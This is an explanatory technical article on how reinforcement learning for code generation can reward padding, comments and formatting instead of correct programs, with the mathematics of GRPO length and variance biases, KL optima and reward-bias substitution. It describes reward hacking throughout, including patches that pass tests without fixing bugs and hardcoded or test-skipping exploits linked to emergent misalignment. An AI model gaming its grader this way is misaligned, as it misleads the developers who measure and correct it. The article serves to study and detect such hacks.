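# Length and Formatting Exploits in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation, and How to Test Whether a Gain Is Genuine

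## How a code-writing model's output becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning for code generation trains a language model to write programs by scoring what it writes. The model produces several answers to a programming problem. A separate program, the grader, gives each answer a number called the reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally apply this method to a model already trained on large collections of text and code. When the score comes from a mechanical check, mainly running the code against tests, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

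The reward is a single number assigned to an answer that contains reasoning, a program, code comments, marks that separate the program from the prose, and often a closing explanation. Some rewards depend only on what the program does when it runs. Others depend on text that never runs, so a model can raise them by writing more or formatting differently, without writing better programs.

### One training step

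Researchers call the model in training the policy, and everything it outputs for one prompt a completion. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function `count_even` that returns how many numbers in a list are even. The policy might produce this completion:

````
I need to count the even numbers. A number is even when dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder.

```python
def count_even(nums):
    """Return how many numbers in nums are even."""
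    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        # n % 2 is 0 for even numbers
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The loop visits each number once, so the running time grows linearly with the list.
````

Three backticks open the code block and three close it; together they form the code fence. An extractor, usually a few lines of code, looks for the fence and passes on only the text inside it, called the extracted code. The grader parses this code into a tree of statements and expressions (an abstract syntax tree, or AST). Parsing fails if the code breaks the grammar of the language. Code that parses then runs on test inputs. For example, `count_even([1, 2, 4])` should return 2, and `count_even([])` should return 0.

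*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, implements a minimal version of the test-running stage as a Python function of about twenty lines. The function writes the code to one file and the tests to another, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the run ends without an error and 0.0 otherwise. Other systems give partial credit. In *ExecVerify* (2026), the reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes 15 of 20 tests receives 0.75 instead of the 0.0 it would get from the textbook's function.

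*Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes a full-scale version. Each completion must contain exactly one marked reasoning section, and its answer must include at least one fenced code block that names its programming language. A completion earns 0.1 for following these rules; otherwise it scores 0 and is not graded further. The grader extracts the first code block in the answer, allowing ten seconds for compilation if it is C++. The code is then run on 20 random tests, the same 20 for every completion in the group, with a limit of four seconds and 300 MB of memory per test. Passing all 20 adds 0.9.

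The `count_even` completion would earn 1.0 under these rules if it had the right marks around its reasoning. If it also had a bug that made it fail a single test, it would earn 0.1. The correct function without a code fence would earn 0, less than a fenced function that fails every test.

Two smaller terms in Mistral's reward depend on text outside the program. A penalty of up to 0.1 applies as the completion nears the maximum length. A bonus of 0.1 goes to completions that use the same language as the problem, which the software checks after removing all code blocks.

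### Three lengths of one completion

"The answers got longer" can mean at least three things. Training systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but plain words separated by spaces serve as well for illustration:

| Part of the `count_even` completion | Words |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before the code | 19 |
| Fence marks | 2 |
| Working code | 20 |
| Docstring (the description in triple quotes) | 8 |
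| Comment | 9 |
| Closing explanation | 15 |

The whole completion is 73 words long, the extracted code is 37, and the code without comments and docstrings is 20. Adding fifty words of closing explanation would change these counts to 123, 37 and 20, while adding fifty words of comments would change them to 123, 87 and 20. Adding a fifty-word helper function that nothing calls would change them to 123, 87 and 70, so even the count without comments and docstrings includes code that never runs.

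### Reward hacking and genuine gain

The designers want a program that does what the problem asks, but no grader measures that in full, so the score used in training is a proxy reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter, formal definition of reward hacking as a case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is rarely met. Over the set of all stochastic policies, it holds for two reward functions only if one of them is constant. Padding may not satisfy the stricter definition, because a policy can double its comments and raise its score while its programs stay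 exactly as correct as before. The wider definition covers that case too.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the "proxy gap" as the true value minus the proxy. Suppose the proxy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 during training while the share of correct programs stays at 0.50. The gap then goes from −0.10 to −0.25, which accounts for the whole apparent improvement. Their survey places verbosity and formatting exploits at the "feature level", where a policy amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores, and the rewriting of tests at the "environment level". Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, make a similar distinction among 54 kinds of code exploit. They class comment flooding, over-verbosity and the gaming of type hints (notes in the code on what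 kind of value a variable holds) as stylistic manipulation, separate from attacks on the tests.

A genuine gain is an improvement in correct program behaviour that survives a change of grader, extractor and tests. The definition includes the extractor because it can produce a gain by itself. Suppose 60 of 100 completions contain a correct program, but 20 of those 60 lack a code fence. A strict extractor, which accepts only fenced code, yields a pass rate of 40%. If training only teaches the policy to always add the fence, the pass rate rises to 60%. The output is then more convenient to use, but the programs are no better. With a lenient extractor that also finds unfenced code, the pass rate would have been 60% both before and after training.

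Tests need changing as well, since a test suite is also a proxy. According to *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026), the standard pass-or-fail reward is reliable only when the suite is complete and its expected outputs are right. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how far real suites fall short, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real Python projects. Rajan instructed a language model to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. On 11 tasks (22.4%), the model wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. A stronger model did so on 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs. One patch set the required variables only for the exact file names that appear in the test. Some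 of these differences may be harmless, since the weaker model's patches differed on an input described in the bug report for only four tasks. Even so, a higher pass rate on the training tests is weak evidence of better programs. Held-out tests, used neither in training nor in choosing which saved version of the model to keep, give stronger evidence.

### From rewards to an update

Many of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of completions for the same prompt and scores each one against the others. The result is the advantage:

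advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of eight completions pass (reward 1) and four fail (reward 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If only one of the eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that nearly all completions get right or nearly all get wrong. When all eight receive the same reward, the group provides no learning signal, and Mistral's system drops such groups from the batch.

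Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes information about the size of reward differences. Suppose all eight programs fail their tests, but one gets a reward of 0.1 for its format while the rest get 0. Its advantage is again +2.65, the same as for a single correct program among seven failures. On hard problems, where every attempt fails, a small secondary reward can therefore determine the direction of the whole update. The variant in *Magistral* subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of a larger batch, so within that batch a difference of 0.1 has a tenth the weight of a difference of 1.

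GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a completion. It raises the probability of all tokens where the advantage is positive and lowers it where the advantage is negative, within a cap on how far one update can go. In the `count_even` example, the sentence about running time receives exactly the same credit as the line that does the counting, although no test depends on it. (The original formula also divides by the length of each completion, which has effects of its own on length.)

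For measuring the finished model, the most common score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all failures. The final score is the average over all problems. If two of ten samples pass, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 0.67, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. They drew 200 samples per problem.

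The score depends heavily on k. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Other protocols reward consistency. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as solved only if all three sampled programs pass. A policy that is right four times in five would score about 0.51 on that measure and 0.99 on pass@3. Training can also change one score but not another. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved majority voting on two mathematics benchmarks but not pass@k. The researchers interpreted this as the model giving correct answers more often without gaining much new ability. Greater reliability is still a genuine gain under the definition above, though a narrower one than solving new problems.

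### What each kind of reward reads

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards for code into three families: checks by tools such as compilers and test runners, comparisons with a reference solution, and learned evaluators. Learned evaluators include reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a numerical score. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade an answer, does similar work. For studying padding, it is more useful to sort rewards by which part of the completion reaches the grader.

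| Reward | What it reads | Where length, markup or idle text can pay | Where it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | The fence and other required marks | Adding the marks, whatever the code does | Length beyond the marks |
| Parse or compile check | Whether the extracted code is well formed | Trivial code that is sure to parse, in place of a risky attempt | Prose outside the fence; comments |
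| Style analyser | The extracted code, without running it | Docstrings and tidy statements that do nothing | Prose outside the fence |
| Similarity score | Wording and structure of the extracted code, against a reference | Code that resembles the reference but contains a fatal bug | Prose; padding unlike the reference |
| Diversity score | Extracted programs from one prompt, against each other | Idle or rearranged code that makes near-copies look different | Prose; anything the comparison ignores |
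| Test execution | Results of running the extracted code | Nowhere, for a given program, once the extractor has found it | Prose, comments, unused functions |
| Reward model | Whatever text enters the network | Any trait common among preferred answers in its training data | Parts removed before scoring |
| LLM judge | Whatever text its prompt contains | Length, layout or confident explanation, if the judge favours them | Parts removed before judging |

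Of the reward sources, test execution is the least open to padding. Longer reasoning cannot change whether a finished function passes its tests, but it can lead the policy to write a better function. Length and correctness then rise together because the extra reasoning improved the code. A longer completion is therefore not proof of reward hacking, even when the reward favors length.

The middle rows all work on extracted code, so text after the closing fence adds nothing to the reward there. Extraction gives less protection against exploits within the code itself. Ouyang and colleagues use Pylint, a style analyser that combines findings about likely errors with those about convention and complexity, so a program can improve its convention and complexity results while its output stays wrong. Similarity scores have a comparable weakness. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often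 scored higher than right ones on BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. Diversity scores depend on the comparison tool. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) uses JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code. JPlag grouped solutions to one problem by method, such as recursive search or dynamic programming with a table, so it responded to more than surface wording.

Learned evaluators need the most protection because they can reward code that doesn't run. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *CodeScaler* that execution filters out broken code by itself, whereas a reward model may give a high score to plausible-looking code that does not even parse. Their extractor accepts only completions with a single well-defined code block that parses, and everything else gets a reward of 0. For valid code, they pass the model's raw score z through ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive, so even a raw score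 of −2 becomes 0.13 and stays above the reward for invalid code. These steps keep prose and broken syntax away from the reward model, but comments and unused functions inside a valid block still get through.

Combining rewards can allow an exploit that one of them alone would prevent. If the total reward is the test result plus a fifth of a style score, eight programs that all fail can still receive different rewards because of their style, and GRPO will train on those differences. Masud and colleagues describe an alternative in which a learned preference score counts only after the program has passed its tests. Style can then affect the ranking only among programs that pass.

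### Relevance to alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Padding hinders this effort first by distorting measurement, since developers who mistake a higher reward for better programming will misjudge both what a model can do and what training has taught it. A more serious worry is that learning to exploit a grader could change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacks in the company's own coding environments also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and found that reward hacking appeared consistently but the wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a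 clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where misalignment scores rose only in the runs that learned to hack. However, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that GPT-4o scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation after fine-tuning on 6,000 completions that cheat on unit tests, although an internal feature associated with misalignment became more active.

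All of this evidence concerns subverted tests. The hacks in Jose and Stastny's environment were ending the program before any test assertion ran and returning memorised answers to the test inputs. The GPT-4o training data contained examples of modifying tests, skipping them or hardcoding their answers. None of these experiments rewarded a model for longer answers or extra comments, so they did not test whether padding has any such effect on wider behaviour.

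## Mathematical analyses of why length and format drift

Completions can grow longer during training even when the grader awards nothing for length. One cause is a flaw in the optimiser, the arithmetic that turns rewards into changes to the policy. Another is a reward that slightly favours some surface trait, which training can amplify into a large change in behaviour. The distinction matters because better tests and a stricter extractor cannot repair a flaw in the optimiser.

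### How dividing by length changes the update

For a group of G completions, where completion i has the advantage Aᵢ, the original GRPO algorithm maximises the following, leaving aside the cap on update size:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in completion i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of its token t under the updated policy, divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it. The factor 1/|oᵢ| turns the sum over tokens into an average, so each token carries a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. Take a group of four in which two programs pass and two fail:

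| Completion | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Correct, long | 800 | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong, long | 800 | −1 | −0.00125 |
| Wrong, short | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |

The two correct completions earned the same reward, but the update raises the probability of each token in the short one four times as strongly as in the long one. It also lowers the probability of each token four times as strongly in the short failure as in the long one. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this as a bias towards short correct answers and long wrong ones.

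Dividing by completion length does not follow from the goal of raising the expected reward. The expected reward is Σ π(o)R(o), summed over all possible completions o, where π(o) is the probability of o. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters, is the average of R(o)∇log π(o) over sampled completions. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so each token's gradient is multiplied by the full R(o), however many tokens there are. Subtracting a baseline such as the group mean leaves the average direction unchanged, because the average of ∇log π(o) is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total is always 1.

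If the advantages stay fixed for one step, dividing each advantage A by the response length |o| gives the right update for a different reward, A/|o|. The rows of the table are in order from best to worst under that reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues remove the division by length and also the division by the group's standard deviation. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), maximises

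(1/G) Σᵢ (1/C) Σₜ ρᵢₜ (Rᵢ − group mean)

where C is a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the policy may generate. With C = 1,000, every token in the table has a weight of +0.0005 or −0.0005, whatever the length of its completion. The algorithm DAPO takes another route, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets beside GRPO's. It divides the sum over the whole group by the group's total token count, here 2,000, so tokens within one group again weigh the same.

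The length bias also affects implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method on which GRPO builds. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found the division in all five public PPO code bases they examined. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where they pack text into blocks of one fixed length and averaging over tokens does no harm. Readers therefore need the loss code, not just the algorithm's name, to tell whether a paper's training runs had the bias.

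The bias would cause drift even with perfect tests, because it does not depend on exploiting the grader. A program that fails its tests earns 0 whether the completion is 200 or 800 tokens long, so the policy gains no reward by writing more. The bias affects reasoning, comments and closing remarks alike, since each token's weight depends on the length of the whole completion. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, point out that it also affects the final solution. An identical function gets a weight of 0.005 per token at the end of a 200-token completion and 0.00125 at the end of an 800-token one.

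### What happened to length in training runs

To test their correction, Dr. GRPO, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Completions lengthened under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, length kept increasing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers with no loss of accuracy. Some growth therefore remains after the correction, but it accompanies rising reward, as expected if longer reasoning helps.

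In other experiments, most of the growth in length also came from wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first shortened and then lengthened substantially, while right answers grew only slightly. *R²PO* (2026) reports a smaller effect on the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average wrong answer had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average right answer had stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* also found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO's averaging.

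One weakness of these averages is that, as training succeeds, the problems a model still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may draw longer answers whatever the optimiser does. Samineni and colleagues partly address this by training a second model only to raise the probability of its correct samples. Its wrong answers did not lengthen, although it too got fewer problems wrong as training went on. But it finished at 53.6% accuracy against 71.4% for GRPO, so the two models were not failing on the same problems. The formula also predicts that right answers get shorter, but they did not on Countdown or GSM8K.

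The direction of drift in the overall average length is harder to predict. In the group of four above, suppose that one update moved the probability of each completion in proportion to its weight. The correct short answer would gain 0.005 and the wrong one would lose 0.005. The changes to the long answers would also cancel out, so the average length would stay the same. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, similarly observe that correct and wrong samples contribute about equally to a GRPO update, so they judge that the length bias has little effect there. This fits poorly with the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO in the earlier experiment, but it does explain what they saw in a related algorithm.

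That algorithm is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). In place of a probability ratio for each token it uses one ratio for the whole completion:

s = (π_new(o) / π_old(o))^(1/|o|)

The exponent makes s a geometric mean over tokens, so the gradient has a factor of 1/|o|, as in GRPO. GSPO also caps updates per completion, so when a completion reaches the cap, all its tokens drop out. In practice, developers set the cap asymmetrically, and more wrong completions than correct ones drop out. The correct completions then dominate the update, and among them the 1/|o| factor favours shorter ones.

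Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct twice, changing only the loss function. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. To correct this, they multiply each completion's loss term by its length, which cancels the 1/|o| factor. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the corrected version scored up to 2.9 percentage points above GSPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 6.9 points above it with a 30-billion-parameter model. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's answers shortened when it trained on one dataset alone and lengthened when the researchers added harder mathematics problems. None of these runs involved code.

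An unrecognised length bias can also distort research on other questions. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained only on its correct samples with one trained only on its wrong samples. When answers were then limited to 8,192 tokens, the model trained on wrong samples lost 5.3 points on AIME24 and the one trained on correct samples lost 3.8. The researchers took this as a sign that correct samples help a model fit its training conditions, which included the same limit. Length bias could also explain the result, since training on wrong samples alone should produce longer answers, and the limit would cut more of them off.

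Mu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the correction of Liu, Chen and colleagues. The losses were now 4.9 and 3.7 points, and the order was the same on a second benchmark, so the main conclusion held, but a smaller result reversed. Without the limit, the model trained on wrong samples had been 0.9 points ahead on AIME24, and after the correction it was 0.5 points behind. Differences that small are close to the noise on a 30-problem benchmark.

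### How dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small bonuses

The second division that Dr. GRPO removes, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, has more to do with format. Suppose all four programs in a group pass their tests, which by itself would give no learning signal, and two of them earn a bonus of 0.01 for a surface trait such as a docstring. The rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01. Their mean is 1.005 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. These are the same advantages as in the group of two passes and two failures, so the policy receives as strong a push towards docstrings as it would towards working code.

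As with the format reward of 0.1 among eight failing programs, the size of the bonus makes no difference when nothing else in the group varies. The bonus has much less effect when correctness varies too. If two programs pass, two fail, and one of each pair has the docstring, the rewards are 1.01, 1.00, 0.01 and 0.00, and the advantages are about +1.01, +0.99, −0.99 and −1.01. The docstring adds about 0.02 to a program's advantage here, compared with 2 in the group where every program passed.

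Such ties are common. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two widely used mathematics datasets, only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. On the rest, correctness alone yields no update. If a secondary reward varies within all of those tied groups, it alone determines the update, at full strength, for more than half of the groups in training. The proportion of groups in which every answer passes also rises as the policy improves, so a bonus that hardly mattered early in a run can dominate later.

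Mu and colleagues used this mechanism deliberately. On problems where at least three quarters of the samples were correct, they added a reward for correct answers shorter than the average correct answer in the group. They applied it to DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model already trained with reinforcement learning. Average length over four benchmarks fell by 25.8%, from 6,057 to 4,492 tokens. Limiting samples to 8,192 tokens during training, without the added reward, shortened answers by 5.6%.

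Shortening answers sometimes reduced accuracy. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the length reward shortened answers by 20.1% but lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 60.8%, whereas the limit alone left accuracy at 62.6%. The length reward was much larger than 0.01, so the experiment shows that a secondary reward can steer a policy through tied groups, but not how small that reward can be and still have this effect.

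Without the division by the standard deviation, the docstring bonus produces advantages of ±0.005, compared with ±0.5 for passing or failing, which restores the proportion between the two rewards. The bonus can still do harm, because when everything in a group passes, only the docstring distinguishes the programs, and the small updates all favor docstrings.

Subtracting the group mean causes a different problem when developers penalise length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) analyses a reward of 1 − γ|o| for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If n of the G answers are correct and their average length is L, the advantage of a correct answer before any scaling is

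(1 − n/G) − γ(|o| − (n/G)L)

The formula compares the answer's length with (n/G)L, which shrinks as the number of wrong answers grows. A fair comparison would use L. Suppose γ is 0.001 and only two of eight programs are correct, with lengths of 100 and 950 tokens. Their average length, L, is 525 tokens, but the formula compares each program with (2/8)L, or about 131. The longer correct program gets an advantage of −0.07, so the update makes a working program less likely. Comparing it with 525 tokens would have given it an advantage of +0.33. A length penalty can therefore suppress long, working solutions to hard problems, where few samples succeed.

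### What a biased reward does under a KL penalty

The calculations so far concern single updates. There is also an exact result for where training ends up if it runs to completion. Many systems subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises

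Σ π(o) [R(o) − β log(π(o) / π_ref(o))]

where π_ref is the reference model. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one completion to another must bring no gain, which requires R(o) − β log(π(o)/π_ref(o)) to be the same for every completion. Solving for π gives the optimum:

π*(o) = π_ref(o) · exp(R(o)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one divides the probability of completion a by that of completion b:

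π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose the reward wrongly gives an extra 0.1 to programs with long docstrings. With β = 0.05 the exponent is 2, and e² is about 7.4, so the odds of a long docstring rise by that factor among programs that are equally correct. If a tenth of the reference model's correct programs had one, the results for different values of β are as follows:

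| β | Factor on the odds | Share with a long docstring after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | over 99.9% |

This bonus usually has little effect on correctness. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 1 between passing and failing multiplies the odds of passing by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the bonus mainly affects the choice among programs with the same test results. The exception is a problem that the reference model almost never solves. Correct programs may remain rare there even after an increase of that size, and the bonus then affects which failing programs the model writes.

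Many recent systems for reasoning and code have no KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop it, arguing that it exists to keep the policy close to text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based check stays accurate when the policy moves away from that text. This is reasonable when the reward depends only on test results, but not when it also includes a style or format term. With β = 0, the optimal policy puts all probability on the completions with the highest reward, so among correct programs, even a bonus of 0.001 would eventually shift all probability to those that earn it. Real runs stop long before that point, and how far they get depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how often the policy samples the rewarded trait.

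In the formula, the scale of the reward matters as well as the ranking. Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the group of four passing programs, GRPO turned a difference of 0.01 into a difference of 2, as if β had been 200 times smaller. A value of β that looks cautious may therefore do very little to restrain a small bonus.

### Why removing one bias may only move it

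Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting a bias from a reward can shift optimisation pressure onto another trait instead of removing it. Such traits tend to occur together in text, and a reward that no longer increases with one of them may still increase with another.

Their analysis starts from a list of measurable features, such as length or expressed confidence, and a fixed set of prompts and answers called the audit set. Over that set they find the weighted sum of features that best predicts the proxy reward. The weight gᵢ on feature φᵢ is the reward's reliance on that feature. The standard correction then subtracts the feature's contribution:

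corrected reward = proxy reward − gᵢφᵢ

On the audit set, the corrected reward has exactly zero reliance on the targeted feature, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. But the policy's answers differ from those in the audit set, especially after training. Lamparth and colleagues therefore classify a correction by comparing two trained policies, one optimised on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They call a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the other features are known.

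| True reward after the correction | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which audit set the developers used to estimate gᵢ, and the researchers treat that sensitivity as a separate failure.

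Their main theorem says that no score computed on the audit set can tell successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection apart. The proof is a small example with three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone. The proxy is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. In the audit set the three features are uncorrelated. The example then applies this one correction to four reference models, whose answers differ only in how length goes together with the other two features. Using the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, and setting β = 1, one gets:

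| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same reward before correction, the same reward after it and the same audit set. Any number calculated from these is therefore also the same, including the reward's accuracy at ranking answers, a win rate or the remaining correlation with length. Adding more test cases to the audit set, or knowing the true reward of every answer in it, would not distinguish the rows, because they differ in the reference model, which the audit never samples.

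The theorem has limits. If the audit answers come from the reference model and β is known, one can estimate the trained policy's behaviour by reweighting those answers with the formula for the optimum. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely produces. The definition of substitution is also broad, because it counts any change in another spurious feature. In the example, confidence falls, whereas the practical worry is that it rises.

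A companion theorem shows that measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, but only for the features that were measured. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found none that reported all of these measurements.

They also tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter reward model minus λ for every 100 tokens. They ran GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts, with four random seeds for each λ value of 0, 4 and 8, for twelve runs in total. They then measured length on held-out chat prompts, knowledge on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. The model also had to state how likely each of its TriviaQA answers was to be right.

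| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and the multiple-choice score showed no sign of harm, but the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible. At λ = 8 both changes were statistically significant, although the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4 they were at or near the threshold for significance.

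Lamparth and colleagues' explanation for the damage is less certain than the damage itself. They reason that reward models favour confident wording and that hedging takes up tokens, so a penalty on tokens removes the hedges first. They did not directly check whether confidence came to have more influence on the reward for the trained policy's answers. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, which would also fit a simpler explanation, that pressure for brevity made the model's factual claims less reliable. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one training set.

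In a second test, which involved no training, the researchers applied two published methods for removing length bias to five reward models, each of which picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One method fits a curve of reward against length over all answers pooled together and subtracts it. On chat prompts, this cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But picking the best answer, like GRPO, involves comparing answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts matters more. On GSM8K, the method raised that correlation from 0.03 to 0.15 for one reward model, and the accuracy of the chosen answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, did better, bringing the within-prompt correlation on chat prompts closer to zero for all five reward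 models.

All of these experiments concern chat and mathematics, not code. The theorems apply to any numerical reward, including one from test execution, but they prove only that substitution is possible, not how often it happens. A length penalty on code completions might remove closing explanations and leave the programs unchanged, or it might remove the reasoning that made them correct. Developers of code models have an advantage in finding out because held-out tests measure the true reward fairly directly. They would still have to count comments, docstrings and unused functions in the programs the policy writes after training.

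## Experiments with reward models and LLM judges

Researchers first measured the effect of length on learned rewards in chat and question answering. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets of preferred and rejected answers. They grouped the answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. These rises accounted for 2% of the total gain on general questions, 27% in dialogue and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The rest came from a shift to longer answers. A reward that measured only closeness to a target length worked about as well as the learned reward. Simulated human raters preferred the model trained on the length-only reward to the starting model 56% of the time on general questions and 64% in dialogue, compared with 58% and 63% for the model trained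 on the learned reward. ODIN (2024) gave the reward model two outputs, one that follows length and one that is uncorrelated with it, and used only the second as the reward in training.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a length-biased reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales rewards within each group kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so a better score did not require longer answers. With code, a learned reward can also be high for a program that cannot run.

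### A reward model for code

Zhu and colleagues tried to train code models without running tests, but existing reward models worked poorly. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 44,000 problems, 24,000 from the DeepCoder collection and 20,000 written by GPT-4o. With Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, the responses rapidly grew much longer, the reward dropped and training collapsed. With AceCodeRM, a reward model made for code, training did not collapse, but the policy got steadily worse.

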